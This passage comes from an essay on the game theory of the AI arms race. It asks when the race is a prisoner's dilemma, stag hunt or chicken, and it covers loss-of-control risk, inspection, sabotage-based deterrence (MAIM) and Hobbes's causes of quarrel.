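P is above S as long as winning is better than losing and catastrophe is not certain, so a side that expects its rival to build will build too. Whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt then depends on whether building alone is better than 0. It is worse than 0 when q|D| is larger than (1 − q)W, where |D| is the size of the loss from catastrophe, and rearranging gives

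q > W / (W + |D|).

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once the chance of losing control is above 10%. If catastrophe is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued on social media earlier in the year that AGI differs from nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons and keep them in reserve, but Ash thinks building AGI amounts to using it, so a country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with. He concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. In the essay's model, 50% is the right threshold only if catastrophe is no worse than victory is good. Ash's point about retaliation is a reason to think S is very low, but a stag hunt can have a low S.

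Most of the disagreement is therefore about how large D is compared with W. The essay treats a ratio of nine to one as conservative, since catastrophe means a complete loss of human control and probably extinction. A commenter pointed out that the head of an AI project might expect superintelligence to cure ageing, and so see winning as the difference between dying and living more or less forever. The reply was that few government officials think this way, though the heads of AI companies might. If so, a company's leaders could be in a prisoner's dilemma while their government, with the same estimate of the danger, was in a stag hunt.

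The model also assumes that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. If the loser's system could cause one too, the danger would be greater when both sides raced than when only one did, and P might fall below S. For a high enough q, each side would then do better to hold back whatever the other did, so neither would need to trust the other or have a sovereign enforce restraint. Game theorists call this game Harmony.

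### Does it matter how bad it would be to lose?

The essay claims that however bad losing is, it never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because L does not appear in the threshold. This is correct within the model, since T and R are the payoffs when the rival holds back, and a rival that isn't building anything cannot win.

But L does affect how much trust each side needs. Suppose W = 1, D = −9, q = 20% and L = −1, so that losing is as bad as winning is good. Then T = −1, P = −1.8 and S = −2.6, and a side should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is more than about 44%. If losing is three times as bad (L = −3), T does not change, but P falls to −2.6 and S to −4.2. The game is still a stag hunt, but the required probability rises to about 62%. Racing is now the risk-dominant choice, so a side that knew nothing about its rival, and therefore put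 the probability at 50%, would build.

The table gives the required probability for other values, still with W = 1 and D = −9. Like the earlier numbers, these are illustrations.

| Chance of losing control | Trust needed if L = −1 | Trust needed if L = −3 | Trust needed if L = −9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| 20% | 44% | 62% | 80% |
| 30% | 26% | 41% | 64% |
| 50% | 11% | 20% | 38% |

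Just above the 10% threshold, the two sides are technically in a stag hunt, but each would have to be almost certain that the other will cooperate. This weakens the essay's conclusion that cooperation with China should be possible given the AI companies' own views of the risk. The essay notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, that Sam Altman has called it "not zero", and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thinks it probably non-negligible. If catastrophe is ninety-nine times as bad as winning is good, the conclusion is well supported, because at a 10% risk each side would need only about 9% confidence that the other will cooperate (with L = −1). If catastrophe is nine times as bad, a 10% risk is exactly at the threshold.

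L matters even more when restraint means going slowly instead of stopping. In the essay's model, nobody is beaten if neither side builds. In RAND's model, somebody reaches AGI first whatever the two countries do, and racing is a way to avoid coming second. Suppose c is still 3 but B, the payoff for coming second, falls from 2 to −6. T is then 3, R is 2, P is −1 and S is −5, which is a prisoner's dilemma. So a country that strongly fears defeat may be able to accept a moratorium, under which nobody wins, and still have reason to cheat on an agreement to go slowly.

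### Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the premises of people who want to race and conclude that the race is an assurance game. They assume without argument that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. They also assume that states are rational, understand what superintelligence would mean, and care above all about their own survival. They then argue that these same premises imply that a race would be extremely dangerous.

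One danger is war. A superintelligence could give a decisive military advantage only if it defeated the other side's nuclear deterrent, so a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Preventing spies from stealing the results would preserve the lead but give the rival more reason to use force. Another danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate its probability, but they point out that a lead is decisive only if AI improves too fast for others to catch up, and that would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even a system that stayed under control would give the few people running it great power over their own country, so an American project could end the liberal democracy its supporters want to defend.

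Given these dangers, Katzke and Futerman think that each state would rather nobody built superintelligence than build it alone. They call the situation a trust dilemma, or assurance game. In their table, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the table gives 2 to the state that holds back and 0 to the one that races. This is probably a slip, because each state would then do better by holding back whatever its rival did. If those two payoffs are swapped, a state should hold back when it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too.

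Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspection could be far from perfect and still work. They argue that the trust a state needs falls as the gap widens between joint restraint and joint racing, and they think the gap is enormous. The trust needed does fall if the gap widens because the technology becomes more dangerous to everyone, as when c rose in RAND's model, but it rises if the gap widens because defeat becomes worse, as in the essay's model. Katzke and Futerman assume that a state regards being at its enemy's mercy as just as bad as human extinction. That corresponds to the last column of the table, where each side must still be 80% sure of the other's restraint when the chance of losing control is 20%.

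One of their own examples works this way. The United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control. It also believes that if it does not build, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control itself. So it builds, knowing that it is risking human extinction. Restraint would look safer only if the United States were more than 90% confident that China was not building.

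Katzke and Futerman also suggest that two states could build trust by showing each other that they are reliably rational. This is too optimistic, because a rational state races when it expects its rival to race.

### What if leaders do not believe the danger?

These payoffs all depend on what the players believe. *The Manhattan Trap* assumes that governments are well informed, so its conclusion applies only to those that are. *Why AGI is not like climate change*, an essay on a personal website, argues that the race remains a prisoner's dilemma as long as both players believe they can race and win. Overfishing eventually changes the payoffs because the fish run out, but with AGI, evidence and persuasion would have to change them beforehand.

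A government may also take the danger seriously and doubt that its rival does. With W = 1 and D = −9, a government that puts the chance of losing control at 20% values building alone at −1 and would rather nobody built. A government that puts it at 5% values building alone at 0.5 and will race whatever its rival does. If the first government thinks it is facing the second kind, it should race as well. The first government therefore needs evidence about its rival's beliefs as much as about its rival's data centres. Xi Jinping has mentioned in a speech the risk of losing control of AI, but according to the August 2026 essay, it is hard for an outsider to know what to make of this.

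*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner on a further difficulty. He expects that governments that understand AI well enough to fear it will also understand that military and economic predominance is at stake. Persuading leaders that superintelligence is possible could then raise W and make L worse, as well as raising their estimate of q. He thinks "breakout" from a treaty would be too tempting, and mentions both the incentive to race ahead and the fear that others will act on it. The incentive exists only if T is above R. In an assurance game, the fear is enough to cause a race, but inspection could reduce that fear.

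### When verification could be enough

The August 2026 essay concludes that a treaty in a stag hunt would not strictly need enforcement, and that verification is the hard part. Katzke and Futerman agree that enforcement would probably be unnecessary, but they add that the prospect of war with a rival may be "enforcement enough", so in their account fear of attack helps keep T low.

Inspectors can provide enough assurance even if they miss some secret projects. Suppose a country needs to be two-thirds sure that its rival is holding back, as in the running example, and begins 50% sure. The inspectors never raise a false alarm, but they miss 40% of the secret projects that exist. If they find nothing, the probability that the rival is holding back rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 71%, and restraint becomes the better choice. A more suspicious country that began only 20% sure would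 be 38% sure after the same report and would still race. It would need inspectors who caught more than seven projects in eight. False alarms also matter, since a mistaken report of a secret project could start the race that both sides were trying to avoid.

Early detection also helps because a country that discovers its rival's breach in time can start racing too, and so loses less than if it held back to the end. It would be speeding up to protect itself, not to punish its rival. If this raised S from 1 to 2 in the running example, the trust needed would fall from two-thirds to one-half.

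Inspectors who see enough to confirm that a country is complying may also see things that help its enemies, and a country may prefer an arms race to that. Katzke and Futerman take this point from work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, but they expect the problem to be small for superintelligence, because a project would need huge data centres that satellites can see and would look different from most civilian AI. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to do it with far less computing power. Their claim about civilian AI is also open to doubt. The leading developers sell general-purpose systems to the public, and training a better commercial model may look from outside much like training a superintelligence. Inspectors would then have to examine what was being trained and how, which is probably what a country would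 least like its rival to learn.

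## Is it a game of chicken, in which each waits for the other to yield?

If two countries racing would be much more dangerous than one racing alone, a country that expects its rival to race may do best to drop out. RAND's model rules this out because it assumes that a second racer adds no danger. In the model, a country that joins a race already under way improves its own chances without making anyone less safe.

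To relax that assumption, suppose everyone bears a cost of c1 if one country races and c2 if two do. The payoffs are the same as in RAND's model, except that c1 replaces c in T and S, and c2 replaces it in P.

Ignoring the danger, a country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by racing, whatever its rival does. This is the racing gain. If the rival is holding back, racing creates the danger c1, so T exceeds R when c1 is below the racing gain. If the rival is already racing, joining in adds only c2 − c1 to the danger, so P exceeds S when c2 − c1 is below the racing gain. These two comparisons give four possible games. The examples in the table use A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, which make the racing gain 2. Like the earlier numbers, these are illustrations, not estimates.

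| Game | c1 | c2 − c1 | Example | T | R | P | S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Below the gain | Below the gain | c1 = 1, c2 = 2 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Assurance game | Above the gain | Below the gain | c1 = 3, c2 = 4 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Chicken | Below the gain | Above the gain | c1 = 1, c2 = 4 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Restraint dominant | Above the gain | Above the gain | c1 = 3, c2 = 6 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

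The harm from joint racing is 4 in both the assurance example and the chicken example, so two governments could agree on how dangerous an all-out race would be and still be in either game. They are in the assurance game if most of the danger is present as soon as one country races, because each would then rather nobody did, and in chicken if most of it arrives with the second racer, because each would then like to be the only one.

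### Who gives way?

In the chicken example, a country that races alone gets 7 and the one that holds back gets 3. This is an equilibrium because neither gains by changing its move. The racer would fall to 6 by holding back, and the other would fall to 2 by racing. There are two such equilibria, and each country prefers the one in which it races.

There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each country chooses at random. If the rival races with probability q, racing averages 7 − 5q and restraint averages 6 − 3q. These are equal when q is one half. Each country then races half the time, so both race at once a quarter of the time, and each averages 4.5. They would average 5 each if they tossed a coin that both could see and the loser held back. The loser would have reason to accept the result as long as it believed the winner would race, because it would then get 3 by holding back and 2 by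 racing.

In a game of chicken, unlike an assurance game, a country that learns through inspection that its rival is holding back should race, because 7 is better than 6. A country also wants its rival to think it is racing, even if it plans to give way, whereas in an assurance game it wants to appear to be going slowly. But a sovereign could use a smaller penalty, since one slightly above 1 makes restraint dominant in this example, compared with one above 2 in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7, 6, 5 and 3.

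When players cannot agree on who yields, each may try to force the other to yield by being the first to commit not to. The political theorist Michael Taylor, in *The Possibility of Cooperation* (1987), argued that many problems of collective action are games of chicken and that this gives people a reason to bind themselves not to cooperate. Suppose that two firms would each rather pay for lobbying that benefits their whole industry than go without it. The first firm to make itself unable to pay leaves the bill to the other. If both do so at once, nobody lobbies. Taylor treated Hobbes's state of nature as a prisoner's dilemma, not as a game of chicken, as Piirimäe notes in *The Explanation of Conflict in Hobbes's Leviathan* (2006).

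A country could commit itself to racing by making large investments that its rival can see and that it cannot undo. If the rival is convinced, it holds back, and the committed country gets 7. A secret project would not put this pressure on the rival. Data centres show that a country is able to race, but they are a weak commitment, because a government that changed its mind could use them to run commercial AI at a safer pace. If both countries commit themselves before either has seen what the other is doing, they get 2 each.

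The public debate does not look much like a game of chicken. The American Enterprise Institute treated Alibaba's plan to reach superintelligence as a reason for the United States not to pause. In chicken, a country should pause if its rival convincingly announces that it will race. The Institute's response fits the prisoner's dilemma or the assurance game better, since in both a country should race if its rival does.

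Chicken also rewards a government for underestimating the danger. Suppose one government believes c2 is 2 and the other believes it is 4. The first has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and will race whatever the other does. If the second knows this, it holds back and gets 3. A government that understood the danger might therefore pretend not to. Piirimäe describes a similar incentive in the state of nature, where people benefit from seeming willing to fight even another fighter. They have to show this willingness by their actions, and those who really fear death less are better at it than those who pretend.

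### Does a second racer add enough danger?

The main objection to this model is that one reckless developer may be enough for a catastrophe. If the first superintelligence to escape control would kill everyone, it makes little difference how many other countries were trying to build one.

The four cases show that the race is a game of chicken only if the first country to race adds less danger than the gain from racing is worth, and the second adds more. The second must therefore add more danger than the first. This can't happen if the accidents are independent. If each racing country has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, whatever the other does, one racer brings a risk of 10% and two bring 19%, so the second adds only nine percentage points. For the race to be a game of chicken, the two countries must make each other more dangerous.

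They might do this by racing closely. A country far ahead of everyone else can stop to examine a system that behaves strangely, while a country with a rival just behind it may not dare to. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for this. In each round, players choose safe or unsafe development, and unsafe development scores higher whatever the other player does. The single-round payoffs are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, the order of Deadlock. But the risk from unsafe choices builds up over the game. Two players who always choose safe development can expect 59 each in total, and two who never do can expect 68 each times their chance of avoiding disaster. Once the chance of disaster is above about 13%, both would do better playing safe.

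In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, however, players who take risks endanger only themselves. The experiment is therefore evidence about how competitors behave, but not about how much harm a close race would do to everyone else. Its main finding also counts against the idea that one country will yield. A country that yields falls behind, and if falling behind makes people reckless, it may not keep yielding for long.

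War could also make two racers more dangerous than one. If both were close to a decisive advantage, each would have a reason to attack before the other finished. But a country that had held back would also have a reason to attack a lone racer, perhaps a stronger reason, since it would have no project of its own. The risk of war may therefore raise c1 as much as c2 − c1, so it is hard to say whether the AI race has the payoffs of chicken, even if close races are more dangerous than others.

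### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A country that holds back doesn't have to let its rival win. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, by means ranging from spying and cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres.

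The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains why rivals would want to stop a state from building superintelligence. If the state keeps control of the superintelligence, it can threaten them, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Rivals therefore have a reason to intervene in either case, and the threat of intervention alone might keep the project from starting.

This is brinkmanship, in which each side raises the risk of a shared disaster, hoping the other will back down first. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) match brinkmanship to chicken and capability races to the prisoner's dilemma in *GT-HARMBENCH*, a set of scenarios for testing how AI models behave in strategic situations. They also had an AI model judge which of six standard games might describe each of 604 strategic risks from AI, and it chose about three per risk on average. A race under threat of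 sabotage could easily fit more than one game.

The threat of sabotage is believable only if sabotage is unlikely to lead to war. In the chicken example, a country that lets its rival race alone gets 3. Suppose that sabotage stops the project and leaves both countries with 5, but that with probability w it starts a war in which both get −10. Sabotage is then worth 5 − 15w on average, which is more than 3 only if w is below about 13%. If it is, a country that expects to be sabotaged will not race, because it would get at most 5 by racing and 6 from joint restraint. The threat then deters both countries from racing, as a sovereign's penalty would.

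If the chance of war is higher, the threat is a bluff, and the racer may call it. But if coming second is so bad that S is 0, sabotage is worth the risk as long as w is below one third. Fear of defeat makes the threat more believable, and it also makes countries willing to carry it out at a much higher risk of war.

According to Longterm Wiki's *MAIM (Mutually Assured AI Malfunction)*, critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubt that states could observe each other's projects well enough or agree on what should trigger an attack, and they worry about escalation. They also think the comparison with nuclear weapons is flawed. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which is hard to mistake for anything else. A state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds, based on a guess about how close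 the rival is, so it might strike a harmless project or wait too long to strike a dangerous one.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to such criticism in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* by arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into a lasting geopolitical advantage. They expect capable states to threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and want measures that would make those threats more stable. That expectation is a good reason to plan for sabotage but a weaker reason to rely on it, because states likely to make such threats may still misjudge what their rivals are doing.

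### Would Hobbes's people give way?

In chicken, a player who is sure that the other will fight prefers to submit. *Hobbes, Harsanyi and the Edge of the Abyss* (Slomp and La Manna, 1996) argues that Hobbes's people have this preference. In its account, they rank dominion over others first, then peace, then subjection, and war last. They differ in how strongly they desire glory, and each knows only their own desire for it. The paper also makes the unusual assumption that they regard violent death as infinitely bad.

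The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that private differences in payoffs can take the place of random choice, so they do not by themselves make rational choice impossible. In the AI example, suppose each country gets a small extra payoff from racing that only it knows about, and that is equally likely to be positive or negative. If each country races only when its extra payoff is positive, each faces a rival that races half the time. Racing and restraint would then be equally good without the extra payoff, so the extra payoff decides each country's choice. Neither country chooses at random, but its choice looks random to a rival that cannot see its extra payoff.

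This solution fails if war is infinitely bad. Suppose the people who most want glory fight and the rest avoid fighting. Each fighter then has some chance of meeting another fighter, and any chance of an infinite loss outweighs a finite gain, so even they should avoid fighting. But if everyone avoids fighting, anyone who attacks gets dominion without a war, and people prefer dominion to peace, so everyone should fight, and the argument starts again.

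Slomp and La Manna conclude that the game has no equilibrium, and they question whether individuals in the state of nature can make rational decisions at all. They suggest that students of Hobbes should ask instead how citizens who already have a government can be persuaded that civil war is irrational. Slomp later argued for abandoning the rational-actor approach to Hobbes, according to Carmichael's review of her book *Thomas Hobbes and the Political Philosophy of Glory* (2000).

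Their conclusion is too strong. The argument shows that there is no rule everyone could follow, but an arrangement in which one person always fights and the other always gives way would still be stable, because the fighter gets dominion and the other stays alive. Hobbes's people could not easily reach it, since they are roughly equal and nothing determines who should take which part. The argument also depends on the loss being infinite. A very large but finite disaster makes racing rare without making the choice impossible. In the AI example, if c2 were 102 instead of 4, each country would race 1% of the time in the mixed equilibrium.

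*Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* gives conditions under which chicken has exactly one equilibrium when players are unsure of each other's payoffs. In the AI example, this happens if the private extra payoff is equally likely to be any value between −1.5 and 1.5. Some countries would then race even if their rival were certain to race, so no country could count on its rival to yield. This rules out the two equilibria in which one country races and the other yields. In the only equilibrium left, each country races half the time, so both race a quarter of the time.

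Treating death as infinitely bad is also doubtful. *To Infinity and Beyond* (1997), a comment on Slomp and La Manna, observes that people may accept certain death rather than betray their colleagues. Piirimäe adds that every option in Hobbes's state of nature carries some risk of death. If so, calling death infinitely bad does not help anyone choose. People still have to compare how likely each option is to kill them, and Hobbes thinks attacking first is often safer.

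Piirimäe also denies that people prefer subjection to war. Hobbes recommends anticipation because it keeps people from being subdued, and he writes in chapter 15 that "most men choose rather to hazard their life, than not to be revenged". Submitting may also leave a person no safer, since a master can send subjects into fights they would otherwise have avoided. These are strong reasons to think that most of Hobbes's people are not playing chicken, at least before anyone has beaten them.

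### Submission and unequal order

If people were willing to submit, they could have order without a sovereign. Piirimäe points out that a population playing chicken can settle into a stable mixture of people who fight and people who give way, and that this is an attractive explanation of how dominance hierarchies limit conflict in societies without a state. Order of this kind would also undermine Hobbes's case for absolute government. Piirimäe thinks this is why Hobbes made everyone resent being undervalued, so that nobody would accept a low position without a fight.

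The order would be unequal. In the AI example, the country that gives way gets 3 and its rival gets 7. The country that gives way would get 6 if both held back, but joint restraint is not stable, because either country could do better by racing alone. It keeps the peace only because it would get even less if it raced too.

Hobbes was willing to accept a peace based on submission if it produced a sovereign. Eggers notes that Hobbes concedes in *Leviathan* that most civil societies began in conquest rather than in a social contract. In chapter 20, Hobbes argues that a conqueror's right to rule comes from the defeated, who promise to obey in return for their lives, and not from the victory itself. He thinks the promise binds them even though they made it out of fear, and that it gives the conqueror the same rights as a sovereign whom people chose.

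Hobbes's people submit after they have lost, when refusing would probably mean death. This does not show that they have the payoffs of chicken, since they might well have preferred to fight while the odds were even.

A country that dropped out of an AI race would still have its government and its weapons, and it could start racing again if its rival's lead turned out to be small. But if the rival gained a decisive advantage, the country that had yielded would be at its mercy. Hobbes's defeated people at least receive their lives in exchange for obedience, while a country that gave way in advance would have to hope for similar terms from a winner that no longer needed its agreement.

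## Do competition, distrust and pride create different games?

How a player ranks the outcomes depends partly on why it fights. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (Standard Ebooks edition), Hobbes gives three causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain, to become masters of other people's families and cattle. Diffidence, meaning distrust, makes them attack for safety, to defend their own. Glory makes them attack for reputation, over "a word, a smile, a different opinion", or any other sign that someone undervalues them, their family, their profession or their nation.

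Two countries could race equally hard, one because it wants the prize and the other because it is afraid. An offer that persuaded the first to slow down might not persuade the second.

### Competition for things that people cannot share

In his earlier book *De Cive*, Hobbes writes that people most often want to hurt each other because they want the same thing and can neither share nor divide it. He concludes that the strongest must have it, and that only fighting can settle who is strongest. Eggers turns this into a game, and separates cases where people need the thing to survive from cases where they could do without it.

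Suppose two starving people find enough food to keep one of them alive. Each can fight for the food or give it up. If only one gives it up, he dies and the other lives. If both fight, each has some chance of living, and if both give it up, both die. If survival counts as 1, death as 0 and an even fight as 0.5, then T is 1, P is 0.5, and R and S are both 0. Eggers adds that Hobbes's people cannot choose to give up the food, because avoiding death is their strongest desire, so he removes that move from the game. The two must then fight, and one wins and the other loses. He calls this a zero-sum game, meaning that one player loses whatever the other gains, and it has no cooperative outcome.

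The conclusion depends more on survival being at stake than on the food being indivisible. If fighting often killed both people, so that each had only a 40% chance of living, they would do better to draw lots, which would give each a 50% chance. Hobbes recommends drawing lots for goods that can't be divided. But the loser of this draw would die if he kept his word, so he might as well fight.

When two people want something they could do without, Eggers thinks they face a prisoner's dilemma if both are dominators and a game of chicken if both are moderates. A moderate would take it unopposed but would rather lose it than fight, so only two dominators end up fighting. Eggers therefore needs some conflicts over vital goods to explain why moderates ever fight. He argues that shortages in some places or at some times would be enough, and that violence would make shortages more common because people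 who expect to be robbed have less reason to grow food.

### Which prizes in AI are indivisible?

A decisive lead is indivisible, since two countries cannot each have the power to dominate the other. But most of what people hope to get from AI can be shared. A new medicine works in both countries whichever discovers it, and several companies can sell AI services in the same market, although only one can have the largest share. In RAND's model, benefits that reach both countries raise A and B by the same amount, so they don't change the first-mover advantage.

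RAND's model is zero-sum when the shared catastrophe cost c is zero. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, T is 8, R and P are both 6, and S is 4, so the two countries' payoffs add up to 12 whatever they do. Racing is the dominant strategy, and the countries would gain nothing by agreeing to stop. When c is above zero, each country does better by c if both hold back than if both race. So rivals for an indivisible prize can have a reason to cooperate if the contest is dangerous.

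A decisive lead also differs from food in that nobody needs it to stay alive. If neither country builds superintelligence, both survive. A government that wants only to survive would seek the lead out of distrust, because its rival might otherwise get it. It could accept an arrangement under which nobody had the lead.

Companies may be closer to Eggers's starving people. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI, so falling far behind could ruin them, whereas Google and Meta have large advertising businesses. On Eggers's account, moderates who could do without the lead would give way rather than enter a ruinous contest, but Google and Meta have not given way. They may believe that their survival does depend on AI, they may want more than survival, or they may not expect the contest to be ruinous.

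### Fear without greed

A country moved only by diffidence can have the payoffs of the assurance game, T = 5, R = 6, P = 3 and S = 1, and race because it is less than two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back. Suppose instead that the country has no interest in getting ahead, so racing alone brings it only 3, the same as joint racing. It will still race if it is less than 40% sure that its rival will hold back, because racing guarantees 3 and holding back might bring only 1.

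It is less clear whether the fear can begin without somebody being greedy or proud. In *De Cive*, Hobbes contrasts a temperate man, who allows others as much as he allows himself, with a man who thinks himself above others and demands their respect. The temperate man wants to hurt people only because he must defend himself against the proud man's violence, so on this account distrust starts with someone else's pride.

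In the English *Leviathan*, the word "Also" suggests that people who enjoy conquest are only an additional reason for anticipation. Eggers points out that in the Latin version of 1668 Hobbes replaced it with a word meaning "because", which makes the conquerors look like the only reason. Eggers still prefers the English text, because the Latin one also derives anticipation from competition and is therefore inconsistent. But the change weakens the claim that Hobbes thought his argument didn't need conquerors. In both versions, however, a person who attacks out of fear need not be greedy himself.

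Fear can also make people fight over things they could have shared. Eggers argues that people who expect shortages will gather as much power and as many goods as they can, so that they never depend on what others hold, and will attack even neighbours who seem peaceful. Similarly, a country that could buy all the AI services it needed from its rival might still build its own, because the rival could stop selling.

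### Caring about standing

Hobbes thinks glory consists in comparison, so if everyone has it, nobody does. Schaefer and Sohn therefore model the state of nature with people who care about how much they have compared with others. A simple version adds to each country's payoff g times its lead over the rival, where g measures how much the country cares about standing. The lead is the country's original payoff minus its rival's, so it is negative for the country that is behind.

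In the assurance game, a country that races alone gets 5 while its rival gets 1, a lead of 4. T therefore becomes 5 + 4g, and S becomes 1 − 4g. R and P stay at 6 and 3, because neither country leads when both make the same move. When g is above 1/4, T is greater than R, so the order becomes T > R > P > S and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers in the table are again illustrations, not estimates.

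| Weight on standing | T | R | P | S | Trust needed for restraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| g = 0 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 67% |
| g = 0.1 | 5.4 | 6 | 3 | 0.6 | 80% |
| g = 0.2 | 5.8 | 6 | 3 | 0.2 | 93% |
| g = 0.5 | 7 | 6 | 3 | −1 | No amount is enough |
| Only standing counts | 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 | No amount is enough |

A little concern for standing makes joint restraint harder to achieve well before it changes the game. At g = 0.2 both countries still prefer joint restraint to any other outcome, but each must be almost certain that the other will hold back before it does the same. In the last row each country cares only about its lead, so joint restraint is worth no more than joint racing. This is a zero-sum game like the one over food, except that nothing is scarce. Making both countries richer or safer would not help, because neither would be further ahead.

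Scholars disagree about how much glory matters to Hobbes's argument. Eggers thinks it makes conflict worse but does not start it, since competition and the need for anticipation are enough to produce a state of war. Schaefer and Sohn think glory motivates moderates too, because where there is no common power, a reputation for weakness or mercy makes someone an appealing target, and a reputation for strength may attract allies. In chapter 10 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes likewise counts a reputation for power as a kind of power because it attracts people who need protection. A country may therefore want to be ahead mainly to be safe, in which case its g should fall as it becomes more secure.

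Mark (2018), in *The Natural Laws of Good Manners*, distinguishes two ways in which Hobbes thinks glory leads to conflict. People compete to be recognised as superior, and they react violently to insults. Interpreters have usually treated the second as a form of the first, which Mark considers a mistake. The two also change the payoffs differently. Suppose a country doesn't enjoy being ahead but would feel humiliated if it held back and was left behind. This lowers S, its payoff in that case, from 1 to 0 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. The country now needs to be 75% sure that its rival will hold back, instead of 67%, before it does so itself. It would still rather hold back with a restrained rival than take advantage of one, whereas a country that cared enough about superiority would prefer to take advantage.

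### What competitors say about their motives

Public statements from 2025 and 2026 fit each motive. Alibaba's plan to reach superintelligence looks like competition for gain, since the company sells computing services. The Trump administration's insistence in its AI Action Plan that the United States must win sounds more like diffidence. President Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins comes closest to glory, since it gives no further reason for winning, but it could also describe an indivisible prize. Mark Zuckerberg's call to slow down geopolitical rivals fits all three motives, because a slower rival takes fewer customers, is less of a threat, and is further behind.

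None of this is good evidence of what the speakers want. Odzuck's *War by Other Means?* quotes Hobbes's warning that phrases such as "I fear" are not certain signs of a passion, because people can use them whether or not they feel it. Speakers also have reasons to claim one motive rather than another. Hobbes says that attacking for one's own preservation is generally allowed, but he treats pride and arrogance as breaches of the laws of nature. So a government that wants to dominate others has reason to say it fears them. A frightened government might boast to avoid looking weak. Executives who want government contracts or lighter regulation have a further reason to talk about national danger.

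A country's choices would be better evidence, if anyone could set up the right choice. Suppose it could choose between 6 for itself and 6 for its rival, or 5 for itself and 1 for its rival, and was certain to get what it chose. A country that took the second would be giving up 1 of its own payoff to be 4 ahead, so its g would be above 1/4. Real choices are rarely so clear, because a frightened country might also give up some of its payoff to keep its rival weak and therefore less dangerous next year. An observer could also learn something from how a government responds to an offer. If it turned down both a guaranteed share of the gains and thorough inspections, one might suspect that it cared about being ahead, but it might only doubt that the guarantee and the inspections were any good.

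### Remedies for each motive

Several of the laws of nature in chapter 15 of *Leviathan* deal with competition. Hobbes wants people to use in common what they cannot divide, and to take disputes to an arbitrator who gains nothing from either side's victory. If someone clings to things that he does not need and others do, Hobbes blames him for the war that follows. In AI, two governments could share medical and scientific results and guarantee each other access to AI services. This would make coming second less harmful, but it would not divide a decisive lead. They would have to hold that lead jointly or agree that nobody would have it, and either way each would need to know that the other was keeping the agreement.

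A share of the profits does little for a country that fears attack. It needs inspection of its rival instead. But inspection fails if g is 0.5, because even a country certain that its rival would hold back would get 7 by racing and only 6 by holding back too.

When competitors care about standing, the terms of an agreement matter as well as its benefits. Suppose an agreement would give one country 8 and the other 5, while joint racing would give each 3. The second country would gain 2 by signing but end up 3 behind the first. If its g is above two-thirds, it will refuse and keep racing. Hobbes saw this problem and argued in chapter 15 that even if nature has made people unequal, each must acknowledge the others as equals, because people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms. He also forbade showing contempt by word or gesture. An agreement that openly treated China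 as the junior party might fail for this reason, even if it would make China safer and richer.

It may also be possible to change what people admire. In *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour and Worthiness*, Hobbes observes that duels are unlawful but still honourable. He expects them to remain so until those who refuse to fight are honoured and those who make the challenge are disgraced. He thinks many duellists have spoken rashly and fight only because they fear dishonour. In the game with g = 0.5, suppose that a country loses 2 in other people's esteem if it races alone and gains 2 if it holds back alone. T falls from 7 to 5 and S rises from −1 to 1, which restores the original assurance game, so inspection can work again. This doesn't require anyone to honour both countries at once for holding back together, which would be difficult if glory is always comparative.

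Hobbes gives the sovereign the power to decide what counts as a mark of honour within a state. A government could use that power on AI companies, for example by giving contracts and public praise to careful developers. Nobody has that power over the United States and China, whose standing depends on the opinions of other governments, scientists and their own citizens. Odzuck argues that Hobbes thought education could not reform some power seekers and tried to give them incentives to behave peacefully instead.

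Those incentives can contradict the law. Odzuck cites a passage in chapter 27 of *Leviathan* about a man who faces the death penalty if he fights a duel. If he refuses, people despise him, and sometimes the sovereign himself thinks him unfit for a command in war. Hobbes concludes that punishing such a man harshly for accepting would be unreasonable. A government that fined companies for unsafe development, then gave its largest contracts to whichever finished first, would put them in much the same position.

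## How much damage can a few reckless players do?

To choose the right remedy for a rival's motive, a player has to know the motive, and in Hobbes's state of nature nobody can be sure of it. Moderates, who prefer joint restraint to exploiting others, look the same from outside as dominators, who don't. An AI developer is a dominator if it would race even when certain that everyone else was holding back. Its only reason may be that it thinks the danger is small.

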